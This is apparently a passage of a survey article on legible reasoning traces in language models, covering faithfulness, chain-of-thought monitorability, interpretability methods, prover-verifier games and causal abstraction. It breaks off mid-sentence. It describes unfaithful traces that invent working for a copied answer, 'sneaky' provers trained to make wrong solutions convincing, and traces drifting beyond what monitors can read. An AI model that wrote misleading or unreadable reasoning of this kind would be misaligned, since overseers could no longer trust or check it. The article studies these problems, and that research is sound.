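# Legible reasoning in language models: one internal strategy or many implementations

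## What is legible reasoning, and what could lie beneath it?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Many current models write out intermediate steps in ordinary sentences before answering a question. These steps are the model's *reasoning trace*, also called its chain of thought. The trace's *legibility* is how well a given reader, human or model, can follow and use it. Traces from quite different models often look alike, with a problem split into parts, some calculation, a check and an occasional false start. It is much harder to find out whether the networks behind them also work alike. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, still call the inner mechanisms elusive.

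### How a language model produces text

Nearly all of these models use a design called the transformer. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, a transformer works on *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. The sixteen models in Usama and Chang's *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) each have between 18 and 80 layers.

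Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one and give some of those tokens more weight than others. Some heads have recognisable functions. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) describes heads that attend to the previous token, and "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely to come next. For example, if "Marta Oyelaran" appears early in a text, a later "Marta" makes "Oyelaran" a likely continuation. After the attention heads, another block of the layer processes each token's vector separately.

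A token's *hidden state* is the vector that the model holds for it at a given layer. Layers mostly add to this vector instead of overwriting it, and researchers call the running total the *residual stream*. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) describes it as the main channel through which one layer's results reach the next. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. This run through the layers, called a *forward pass*, yields a single token, which the software appends to the text before the next pass begins.

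Within one forward pass, information moves only upward through the layers. Attention lets a token draw on earlier tokens, but only on what the model held for them at the same depth. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that information can get from a late layer back to an early one only through the text the model writes. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the trace, which serves as working memory. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, note that a single pass can carry out a fixed sequence of operations but struggles with a search whose length depends on the problem.

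The amount a model can do before it hits that limit is growing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better text prediction in the underlying model to better reasoning when the model writes no trace.

### Where today's traces come from

People first got traces by asking for them: around 2022, researchers found that telling a model to work step by step improved its answers. Others then trained models on worked solutions. The larger change came with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and a reward strengthens whatever worked. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that he and his colleagues saw the first results that made them confident they could scale up this training in mid-2023.

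In the basic form of this training, the model gets a problem whose answer a program can check, such as an equation or a piece of code with tests. It writes many attempts, each a trace followed by an answer. The program marks the answers, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Nobody marks the trace. Korbak and colleagues compare it to the model's internal activity, because training shapes both only through their contribution to a rewarded answer.

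Reasoning models can write at length, but how much they write varies by model. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 traces from twelve models and found that the average length per model ranged from 686 to 5,716 tokens.

It is a little surprising, then, that the traces are readable at all. Korbak and colleagues suggest this is a habit the model learned from an enormous amount of human text before any reinforcement learning, so it still uses words much as people do. They also warn that more training on outcomes alone could erode this habit.

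### Legible, faithful, useful to a monitor

Suppose a model is given a worksheet that asks for 17 × 24 and has the answer key, 408, at the bottom of the page. In its trace, the model writes that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and together they make 408.

Anyone who knows arithmetic can follow this, so the trace is legible. Legibility is different from *faithfulness*, which is how far the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. The trace is faithful if the network worked out the two products and added them, but unfaithful if it took 408 from the key and produced the working to fit. The text is the same in both cases, so reading it cannot show which one happened.

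A monitor is a person or program that inspects traces for something in particular. It can use this trace to check for arithmetic errors regardless of how the model got its answer, but not to detect that the model copied. Conversely, a trace in private shorthand might record the computation exactly even though most people couldn't read it, and a program trained on that shorthand could still use it.

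*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) counts a reasoning trace as legible if the person who asked the question could follow it, even when the reasoning is confused or wrong. A trace in flawless Chinese gets the lowest score if the question was in English. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as faithful only if the network's internal activity encodes the step's content and that encoding contributes causally to the output. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, calls an AI agent monitorable to the extent that an overseer can catch it doing something undesirable. It adds that many of the properties that support monitorability are weakening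 in the newest models.

Li and colleagues also show how a monitor can misjudge a readable trace. They gave a jury of three OpenAI models security analyses written by DeepSeek-14B, along with the original code and the reference answers. The jury labeled each analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect. It chose the right label 42% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have been right 53% of the time. One analysis blamed a memory overflow on null characters inside a string. It was clearly written and the jury accepted it unanimously, but the overflow could not happen because all the functions involved stop at the same null character.

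In a second study, a monitor correctly identified when a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer. A rule using only the final answer did equally well, so this result does not show that reading the traces helped. Seven analyses of the network's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism for the behaviour, so nobody knows whether the traces were faithful.

### Tools for looking inside

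Researchers cannot determine from the text alone what produced it, so they examine the network's internals. They can train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from hidden states. If the probe works, the information is present in an accessible form, but the model may not use it.

A *causal intervention* changes, replaces or removes part of a model's internal activity to see whether the output changes. The most common version is activation patching. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes it as running the model on an altered input while pasting in activity from a run on the original input. If the original output comes back, the patched location matters to the computation.

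*Steering* means adding a vector to a model's hidden states to change what it does. Researchers usually build the vector from the difference between the model's activity under two contrasting conditions.

A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components that carries out a particular task. One much-studied circuit in the small model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to" with the name that appeared only once.

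Li and colleagues' security study illustrates the difference between reading a model's hidden states and intervening on them. Their probes detected whether a trace contained a given reasoning step, scoring between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. But classifiers that saw only the text did about as well, so the probes may have picked up only the words the model had just read. The researchers then erased the direction in the hidden states that one probe relied on. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they erased random directions. This is causal evidence, but it is statistically borderline and covers only one step in one model.

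### One strategy or many mechanisms?

To compare models, it helps to separate a *strategy* (the algorithm that gets a model from problem to answer) from its *implementation* (the weights, components and hidden states that carry out the algorithm). For example, two calculators with different chips can both do long multiplication.

Under the *single-strategy hypothesis*, capable models share one strategy, and legible reasoning is its visible side. This is plausible because the models have similar designs, learn from overlapping text by the same next-token objective, and must all write down intermediate results when a problem is long enough. Some problems, such as sums, also have a limited number of correct solution methods.

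*Universality* is the hypothesis that separately trained networks converge on the same features, circuits or algorithms. A related idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of 2024, is that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow. Trott infers that, if this is right, larger and better models might also converge on similar mechanisms. Usama and Chang set out to test this inference because models could represent a problem similarly and still reason about it differently.

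According to the *many-mechanisms hypothesis*, legibility is a surface property that quite different internal processes can produce. Philosophers use the term *multiple realisability* for the general thesis that different mechanisms can produce the same property or function. Training gives the hypothesis some support, because a reward for the right answer does not depend on how the network reached it.

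Studies of models' internals suggest that the same ability can be implemented in different ways. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model adding 36 and 59 through several simultaneous processes, none of which is the column addition that children learn. Separate machinery handles features such as the sum's last digit. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) concludes that one ability may rest on different mechanisms even in networks with the same architecture and training data. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) disputes the assumption that each ability has a single mechanism within a given model.

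A third possibility is that the answer depends on the level of description. Two models might both add column by column in their traces while one looks up the sum of each pair of digits and the other calculates it. They would share a strategy in the written steps but carry out each step differently. This may well be true, but it is also the hardest of the three positions to disprove, since almost any two systems match under a vague enough description. It can be tested only if researchers specify the level before comparing the models.

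The three positions lead to different expectations in four kinds of experiment.

| Where to look | Single strategy | Many mechanisms | Depends on the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks trained on one task | Separate training runs end in the same algorithm | Runs reach equal accuracy by different algorithms | Runs share an outline of the algorithm and differ in its details |
| Circuits within one model | One circuit carries a given step, and removing it removes the step | Several circuits with little overlap can each do the job | Different circuits compute the same intermediate results |
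| Geometry of hidden states (their pattern of distances and directions) | Models stay similar while they work towards an answer, most of all when they succeed | Models are similar while they take in the question and diverge afterwards | Similarity appears for some kinds of information and not for others |
| Exchange of parts between models | A probe or steering vector from one model works in another after a simple conversion | Transfer fails, or needs fresh training for each pair | Broad content transfers and fine machinery does not |

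Some of these experiments provide stronger evidence than others. Researchers can analyze small networks completely, but these networks do arithmetic or logic puzzles and write no prose, so the findings may not hold for a model trained on much of the internet. Circuit studies are biased towards finding a single strategy, because a search that stops at its first success will always find just one circuit. Similar geometry is weak evidence by itself, since two models may resemble each other only because they have just processed the same question.

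Exchanging components between models is the more demanding test. If a component from one model changes another's reasoning in the expected way, the two models must share something that causally affects their reasoning. A failed exchange is harder to interpret, because the problem may be in the conversion between the two models' hidden states.

The practical question is whether a finding about one model's reasoning applies to other models. Trott asks which other models are likely to have a circuit found in GPT-2, and what would justify the answer. He finds no settled principles for answering this, and no agreement on what a representative sample of language models would be.

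The problem is most serious for the strongest models. Nwadike and colleagues note that the developers of many frontier models do not share weights or internal activity, so outside researchers study open models and hope the results extend to closed ones. If capable models share a strategy, that hope is reasonable, and a method for spotting unfaithful steps in one model should work on another with modest adjustment. If they do not, researchers have to repeat the work for every new model, and possibly for every new training run of the same model.

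## Is legibility one property, and how does training produce it?

Whether a trace is legible depends on who reads it and what that reader wants from it. Researchers have used very different readers and tasks, and their results can differ widely. For example, an AI judge gave traces from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from 2025, 99.2% for legibility, but human raters put them last among four kinds of explanation. When two small models had to finish half-written traces, R1's helped them more than those of nine of the eleven other models in the same experiment.

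### What researchers have measured

The strictest definition comes from a group at OpenAI. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, call a solution legible if its reasoning is clear and easy to check. They make this precise with two models, a *prover* that writes solutions and a *verifier*, usually much smaller, that scores them between 0 and 1. The prover's work is checkable under two conditions:

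- *Completeness*: every solution the prover writes is correct, and the verifier accepts it.
- *Soundness*: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same model family could write.

Real networks only approximate this. To test whether people benefit too, the researchers gave contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. By this definition, a smoothly written solution with a well-hidden mistake counts against legibility.

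The same solution could get full marks for legibility from Emmons and colleagues' AI judge, which scores legibility from 0 to 4 based only on whether a person could follow the text. The judge gives a separate score for *coverage*, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. It graded only correct answers to hard questions, and all five models scored between 97% and 100% for legibility. A measure like this would detect traces that had turned to gibberish, but it barely distinguishes one model from another.

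In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people how well they could follow and anticipate the reasoning in answers to questions about dates and events. Each person saw only one kind of text: R1's own traces, summaries of those traces, explanations that another model wrote afterwards, or short traces that a program assembled from the relevant facts. People found R1's traces the hardest to follow, rating them about 3.4 out of 5 on average, while the program's traces scored above 4.5 on every question about readability. The researchers also trained four small models on each kind of text. For three of the four, training on R1's traces gave the most accurate results, and training on the program's traces gave some of the least accurate.

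People's ratings of a trace do not predict how well they can check it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats and planted errors in some of the solutions. Their 50 participants preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but were better at detecting and locating errors in plain step-by-step text. They also mistook correct solutions for wrong ones more often in the formats they preferred.

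### Usefulness to a weaker model

Roytburg and colleagues wanted a measure that rewards traces for including the steps that lead to an answer. A trace that contains only "the answer is 5" is short and easy to read, but it doesn't show the reader how to solve the problem. Their measure, *transfer utility*, is how much a trace helps a weaker model reach the right answer.

The 84,396 traces came from twelve open models working on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, 448 graduate-level science questions and 1,585 logic questions from law-school admission tests. The readers were Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B (about one billion). The researchers showed a reader the opening of each trace that had led to a correct answer and let it continue to its own answer. They repeated this with longer and longer openings and grouped the results at 50 points, from 2% to 100% of the trace.

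For a model $T$, let $\mu_T(x)$ be the readers' accuracy after the first $x$ per cent of a trace, averaged over traces and over the two readers. *First-order transfer utility* is the mean of this accuracy over the set $X_T$ of grid points that have a value:

$$\mathrm{FOTU}(T)=\frac{1}{|X_T|}\sum_{x\in X_T}\mu_T(x)$$

A high score means that readers get the answer right from early on. *Second-order transfer utility* concerns when the help arrives. For each trace, take the earliest point at which reader $W$ answers correctly, and let $h_{T,W}(x)$ be the share of traces for which that point is $x$. With $S$ as the set of readers and $X$ as the whole grid,

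$$H_W=\sum_{x\in X}h_{T,W}(x)\,\log\frac{1}{h_{T,W}(x)},\qquad \mathrm{SOTU}(T)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{W\in S}\frac{H_W}{\log|X|}$$

$H_W$ is the entropy of the points at which reader $W$ first succeeds, and dividing by $\log|X|$ scales it to between 0 and 1. The result is 0 if the reader always first succeeds at the same point and 1 if the points of first success are spread evenly over the grid. The researchers meant it to detect models that reveal the answer at the start or hold back the crucial step until the end.

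A small example shows how the two scores behave. Suppose there is one reader, four problems and a grid of four points (25%, 50%, 75% and 100%), and that once the reader gets a problem right, it also gets it right at every later point.

| Model | Where the reader first succeeds on each problem | Reader's accuracy at the four points | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
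| B | 25, 50, 75, 100 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.625 | 1 |
| C | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

For model B, the first-order score is (0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 1) / 4 = 0.625. Each point has a quarter of the first successes, so the entropy is log 4, and dividing by log 4 gives 1.

Model A's scores show that a perfect first-order score forces the second-order score to zero. In the real data the two scores correlate at about −0.51, and some of that negative correlation must come from how the scores are defined rather than from how the models behave. The second-order score also compares traces with one another, so a model whose traces each contain a single sudden revelation, in a different place each time, would score as well as one that explains things gradually.

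The headline result is that more accurate models tend to write less useful traces. The correlation between accuracy and first-order utility is about −0.39, or −0.37 after controlling for length. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, answered 81% of the questions correctly but ranked eleventh of twelve for first-order utility. Emmons and colleagues' judge had given the same model 99.7%.

Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are big exceptions, though. They were next in accuracy after the two GPT-OSS models, but came first and third for first-order utility. Across the twelve models, overall ranks on accuracy and utility have a correlation of only about −0.17, and twelve models are too few to settle a relationship this weak. Length has a stronger correlation, at +0.68, with longer traces tending to help the readers.

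Roytburg and colleagues also ranked the models on three measures of efficiency: how short the traces are, how rarely they repeat themselves and how rarely they change course. No model ranked in the top three on all five measures. Gemma-3-12B came closest, ranking in the top three on four measures and seventh on first-order utility, and it was the least accurate of the twelve models.

Legibility therefore looks like a family of loosely related properties, but each model's position within a given measure is steady. Rankings for first-order utility correlate at 0.81 on average across problem sets, whereas accuracy rankings for science and mathematics correlate at only 0.52. Swapping one small reader for the other hardly changes the order (0.90), and a third reader with seven billion parameters gives mostly the same order as both. The leading models don't owe their positions to stating the answer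 early, because the ranking stays much the same (0.84 on average) when the researchers use only the part of each trace before the answer first appears.

So transfer utility reflects a real trait of each model, most likely how much the model spells out when it writes. Two models could share that habit and still solve problems in different ways. All the readers were small language models, and nobody has checked whether people would rank the traces in the same order.

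The trait has practical value in some subjects. When the researchers planted errors in mathematical traces and asked Phi-3-Mini to flag the wrong ones, its flags were more accurate on traces from models with higher first-order utility (correlation of 0.90). In science, the relationship disappeared once they controlled for length. They suggest that small models lack the facts needed to check graduate-level chemistry, however well a trace sets out the steps.

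### What happens when training rewards only the answer

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does not constrain the text of the trace, which sometimes becomes harder to read. Kirchner and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on grade-school mathematics problems. Its solutions grew longer, worked each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Human contractors became slower and less accurate at judging the solutions.

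Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) used an AI judge to score the legibility of traces from 14 finished models on graduate-level science questions. Of the ten reasoning models, all except the Claude models sometimes produced garbled text before giving a readable answer. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained further to make R1, almost never did. This suggests that reinforcement learning causes the garbling.

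Jose then took traces from QwQ, another open reasoning model, cut each one where it became illegible and made the model answer immediately. Wrong answers rose by 36%. The cut removed both the garbled text and any sensible steps after it, so the increase doesn't by itself show that the garbled text helped. In a separate test with 100 attempts at each question, legible traces were about as likely as illegible ones to end in the right answer.

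The result for R1 has not held up. The blogger nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with a different company hosting the model (*r1 cot illegibility revisited*). The average illegibility score fell from 4.31 to 2.28, and the share of seriously garbled traces fell from a fifth to zero. Accuracy rose from 36.6% to 40.5%. The first host had probably set the model up badly. Jose found this convincing and conceded that some of the paper's claims lack good evidence. He thinks the QwQ results depend less on the host, but he isn't confident.

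*What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes a second failed attempt to reproduce the R1 result. It says the judge marked traces down for switching languages or sounding confused, even when a reader could still follow them. But it also notes that Apollo Research and METR, two groups that test AI models, found garbled phrases like "parted disclaim marinade" in traces from OpenAI's models.

A more careful account of the cause arrived in October 2026. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, treat the problem as *language drift*, a growing distance between a model's writing and human writing. They define the drift of a model $\pi$ as

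$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P^{HL}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a question and $P^{HL}$ gives the probability of each trace and answer in human writing. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is large when the model gives very low probability to things that people would write. Sullivan and Koller prove three theorems about this quantity:

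- Under reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer, drift has no upper limit. The reward depends on how often the model gives the right answer, whatever trace comes before it.
- Under *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate a fixed set of worked solutions, drift has a finite limit, because the solutions themselves are a fixed distance from human writing.
- Whatever cap someone puts on drift, a looser cap allows a higher maximum reward.

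The last theorem does not quite show that readable traces and top performance are in conflict, as Sullivan and Koller take it to. Their definition of drift covers the answer as well as the trace, so a model that becomes more certain of the right answer counts as having drifted, even if its traces stay in plain English. They reply that on problems people get wrong, a model with unchanged, human-like traces would be attaching right answers to wrong reasoning, so its words must have changed their meaning. But a model can also write something correct that people would hardly ever have written, such as a new proof in ordinary mathematical English, which a mathematician can still read.

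Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on grade-school mathematics, with five runs of each training method per model. They then gave other small models increasingly long portions of each trace, without the question, and had them predict the answer of the model that produced it. For Llama and Gemma, the traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow than those from imitation, even at similar accuracy. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

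They attribute the drift to models having to discover new behaviour. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma could solve hardly any at the start. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on three models and one set of problems, and only one of the models avoided the drift.

Sullivan and Koller also had separate runs of the same model read one another's traces. Llama and Gemma runs that had gone through reinforcement learning were worse at this than runs trained by imitation, and they infer that each run drifts in its own direction. The comparison is confounded because the training method changes the readers as well as the traces. If the inference is right, runs with the same model and data can come to write differently, but that would not mean they solve the problem differently.

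### Training a model to write for a reader

If rewarding answers alone can make a trace harder to read, an obvious remedy is to include a reader in training. Kirchner and colleagues did this with a *prover-verifier game*. In each round, they first train a small verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using samples from earlier provers. They then train the prover, whose prompt assigns it either a "helpful" or a "sneaky" role. They reward the helpful prover for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for *incorrect* solutions that convince it. The sneaky solutions go into the next verifier's training data, so later mistakes have to be subtler to convince the verifier.

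By the end, the helpful prover was much more accurate than the original model, and contractors could check its solutions just as easily. The researchers were surprised that writing for a small network also helped people.

The game worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and roughly a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Solutions were accurate but hard to read when the verifier was as large as the prover, and training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than the smallest that worked. Poor settings might explain these failures. Still, it makes sense that training would do little to make a prover spell out its steps when the verifier is equally capable.

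Training for readability lowered accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. The prover in the game reached about 60% accuracy, compared with about 80% for a model trained only to be correct.

The legibility tax may depend on the training method. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, cut a model's reasoning traces at 25%, 50% and 75% and had three listener models finish them. They rewarded the model whenever a listener reached the same answer as it did, right or wrong. For Qwen3-14B, this raised legibility, as scored by an AI judge, by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Rewarding only correct answers lowered it by 2.1 points.

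Training the model only to write for listeners lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on average. The researchers then added a separate round of training that corrected the final answers and excluded the traces from the calculation. Accuracy ended 1.8 points above the original model's, and about 0.9 points of the gain in legibility remained. These are small shifts near the top of the scale, but they go against the idea that making a model more readable must always lower its accuracy.

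### Giving the writing to another model

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, train a *solver* solely for correctness and then freeze it. A second model, the *translator*, rewrites the solver's solution so that a small verifier can check it. The translator must keep the solver's answer, and it loses reward if it makes a wrong answer unusually convincing. A sneaky version of the translator plays the same role as the sneaky prover in the original game.

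On a test of 1,024 grade-school problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator's versions got 56.9% right. A model trained with a version of the ordinary game got only 22.3% right. That figure probably understates the ordinary game's performance. Kim and Lee point out that its prover could not reason before writing its proof, which could account for some of the gap.

Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it ends in the solver's answer, as 99.8% did. This is a much weaker requirement than faithfulness to the computation that produced the answer. They did not test the translations on people, and report only that the text generally became shorter and better structured during training.

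### What a readable trace reveals about the solver

In the decoupled game, the translator writes the readable text but does not solve the problem. The reward does not require the translator to keep the solver's method. If the solver finds an answer by trying out numbers, the translator can present a neat algebraic derivation of the same answer, and the verifier may well score it higher. One translator could also rewrite the work of several solvers in the same style, even if their methods differ. Someone who read only the translations would conclude that the solvers shared a strategy.

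Something similar already happens in commercial products. The companies behind the leading closed models release only summaries of the traces, so users read a rewritten account. Roytburg and colleagues left these models out of their study for that reason. Similarities between the summaries may come from the summarising.

Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They distinguish legibility from explaining how a model reasoned, and say that either can exist without the other. They call text legible if a reader can check the solution without considering how the prover reached it.

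A good reply to this argument is that an ordinary reasoning model has no translator. One network works on the problem, writes the trace, and reads its own text back as it goes. Emmons and colleagues argue that on a hard enough problem the trace becomes a necessary part of the computation, so the model cannot simply add it afterwards. Sivakumaran and colleagues' results give this reply some support by showing that readability and reliance on the trace can improve together in a network that does both jobs. After training with listeners, Qwen3-14B's traces were easier to read, and its answers depended on them slightly more, in that mistakes planted in the trace were more likely to spoil the answer.

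The reply makes it more reasonable to treat a trace as evidence, at least for hard problems. But a single network can contain separate machinery for finding an answer and for describing how one might find it, as with the model that copies 408 from the answer key and then writes out the multiplication. Even when a model uses its written steps, the text shows which intermediate results it used but not how it got each one.

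## When do two models count as using the same strategy?

Suppose two networks each have to determine whether a list is a permutation of the numbers 1 to *n*, meaning that it contains each of them exactly once. For *n* = 3, [3, 1, 2] is a permutation and [1, 2, 2] is not. One way to check is to sort the list and compare the result with 1, 2, 3. Another is to count duplicates, because if three numbers from 1 to 3 are all different, none can be missing.

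A network that sorts and a network that counts give the same answers. Whether they use the same strategy depends on how much detail the comparison includes.

### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr proposed describing an information-processing system at three levels, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies these levels to neural networks. The *computational* level is what the system works out, in this case whether the list is a permutation. The *algorithmic* level is the series of steps it uses, such as sorting and then comparing. The *implementational* level is the physical or numerical form of those steps, such as circuits in a phone or weights and hidden states in a network.

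A sorting network and a counting network match at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. Two sorting networks match at both levels, even if one holds the sorted list in its second layer and the other in its fifth. Separately trained networks rarely match at the implementational level, because their weights start from different random values.

The boundaries between levels are not sharp. If one network sorts upwards and another downwards, people could reasonably disagree about whether they share an algorithm. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. An ordinary computer runs a program that exists separately from the chip, but a trained network has only its weights, and researchers have to work out which algorithm those weights carry out. Without that work, as *The Cognitive Revolution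 in Interpretability* (2024) points out, the only algorithm anyone can name is the forward pass. That description fits the sorting network and the counting network equally well.

### Strong and weak universality

The universality hypothesis has a strong and a weak form. *Strong universality*, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes it, holds that the same core features and circuits arise in all networks that learn similar tasks from similar data by similar techniques. *Weak universality* requires only that the networks learn the same algorithm, which each may encode in its own way. For example, if all permutation detectors sorted but stored the sorted list differently, only weak universality would hold. If some sorted and others counted, neither form would hold.

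*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found evidence for the weak form in small networks trained on group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. All the networks implemented variants of one algorithm, but with different sets of internal representations.

Even this division is fairly coarse. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) separates four ways networks can agree: they can produce the same outputs, follow the same steps, represent the same information, or contain individual components that do the same jobs. For example, two networks could both represent whether a list has duplicates, while only one of them uses that information to answer.

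The single-strategy hypothesis about legible reasoning requires only weak universality. It could still be true if every model had its own circuits, as long as those circuits carried out the same steps.

### Testing whether a network implements an algorithm

The standard test is *causal abstraction*. Researchers write down a candidate algorithm with its intermediate results, look for where the network holds each result, and check that changing the result there has the same effect as changing it in the algorithm.

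Researchers usually make this change with an *interchange intervention*, a form of activation patching. They run the network on one input, the *base*, and replace one intermediate result with its value from a run on another input, the *source*.

Neither the base input [2, 2, 3] nor the source input [1, 1, 3] is a permutation, so the correct answer for both is "no". If a network sorts, some part of its hidden state should hold the smallest number in the list. Replacing the base's smallest number, 2, with the source's, 1, turns the sorted list 2, 2, 3 into 1, 2, 3, so the network should wrongly answer "yes". If the network counts duplicates instead, some part of its hidden state should record that the list has one. Both lists have a duplicate, so swapping that record should leave the answer at "no". The two algorithms give the same answer on every ordinary input, but they can give different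 answers when researchers replace part of the hidden state.

A network may spread one intermediate result over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map* $\phi$, a reversible function that converts the hidden state into new coordinates in which the result should occupy a few places of its own. They swap those places and convert back:

$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(M\,\phi(h_{\text{source}})+(I-M)\,\phi(h_{\text{base}})\big)$$

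Here $h_{\text{source}}$ and $h_{\text{base}}$ are the two hidden states, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $M$ picks out the coordinates to swap. The network then continues from $h'$. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. *Distributed alignment search*, the most common version of the test, trains $\phi$ to maximize this accuracy.

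*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends this as an account of what it means for any physical system to carry out a computation. It also acknowledges that looser rules about which maps are allowed may permit too many claims about what a system represents.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map $\phi$ can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions *every* algorithm for a task fits *every* network that solves it. The assumptions include that different inputs always give different hidden states, and that every possible answer has some hidden state that produces it. Roughly speaking, a flexible enough map can recover the inputs from the hidden states, compute the algorithm's answer, and output a hidden state that produces that answer. The algorithm then fits because of computation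 done by the map, not the network.

Sutter and colleagues found this in practice with untrained language models from the Pythia family. The task was to complete a sentence with the name that had appeared only once. The models could not do this at all, but with a flexible map they reached 100% interchange accuracy for an algorithm that solves the task. They measured this accuracy on sentences kept out of the map's training, so testing a map on more examples of the same kind is not enough to show that a model uses the algorithm.

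Restricting $\phi$ to linear maps, such as rotations, removes this problem. The fit was then poor in the untrained models and became close to perfect only as a model learned the task. But linear maps miss anything a network encodes non-linearly, and there is good evidence that networks encode some things that way.

A linear map can also find an algorithm that the model doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. Its hidden state also has a direction that separates "man" from "woman" but plays no part in choosing the verb. A linear map can tie the two directions together, so that a swap from a sentence about a woman to one about a man pushes the verb towards the plural. The model then passes the test for an absurd algorithm in which gender decides between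 "is" and "are". The researchers then found such *parasite features* in trained models, both in grammatical agreement and in two-digit addition. They conclude that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for a claim about a network's algorithm.

### One network, many passing explanations

Several explanations may pass the tests for a single network, even without a flexible map. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this *non-identifiability*. They studied networks small enough to check every possible explanation. The first had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

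They first looked for circuits and then asked what each one computed. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and each could be read as a series of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. Then they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that could hold their intermediate results. Both algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly, with 159 successful placements in total.

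As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading.

These numbers probably overstate the difficulty for language models. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so competing explanations have few places to differ. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of valid explanations fell as gates were added, up to about four. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, so scale alone does not remove the problem.

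They point out that this may not matter for some purposes. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and an engineer who wants to control a network may be happy with any explanation that works. But it matters a good deal when comparing models. If a sorting explanation and a counting explanation can both fit the same network, then finding that the sorting explanation fits two networks does not show that they share a strategy, because the counting explanation might fit each of them just as well.

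### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, get around part of this problem by asking only whether two models run the same algorithm, without trying to say which. Their principle is that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Since nobody can list every such network, they use a sample. Their test, called *congruity*, works as follows:

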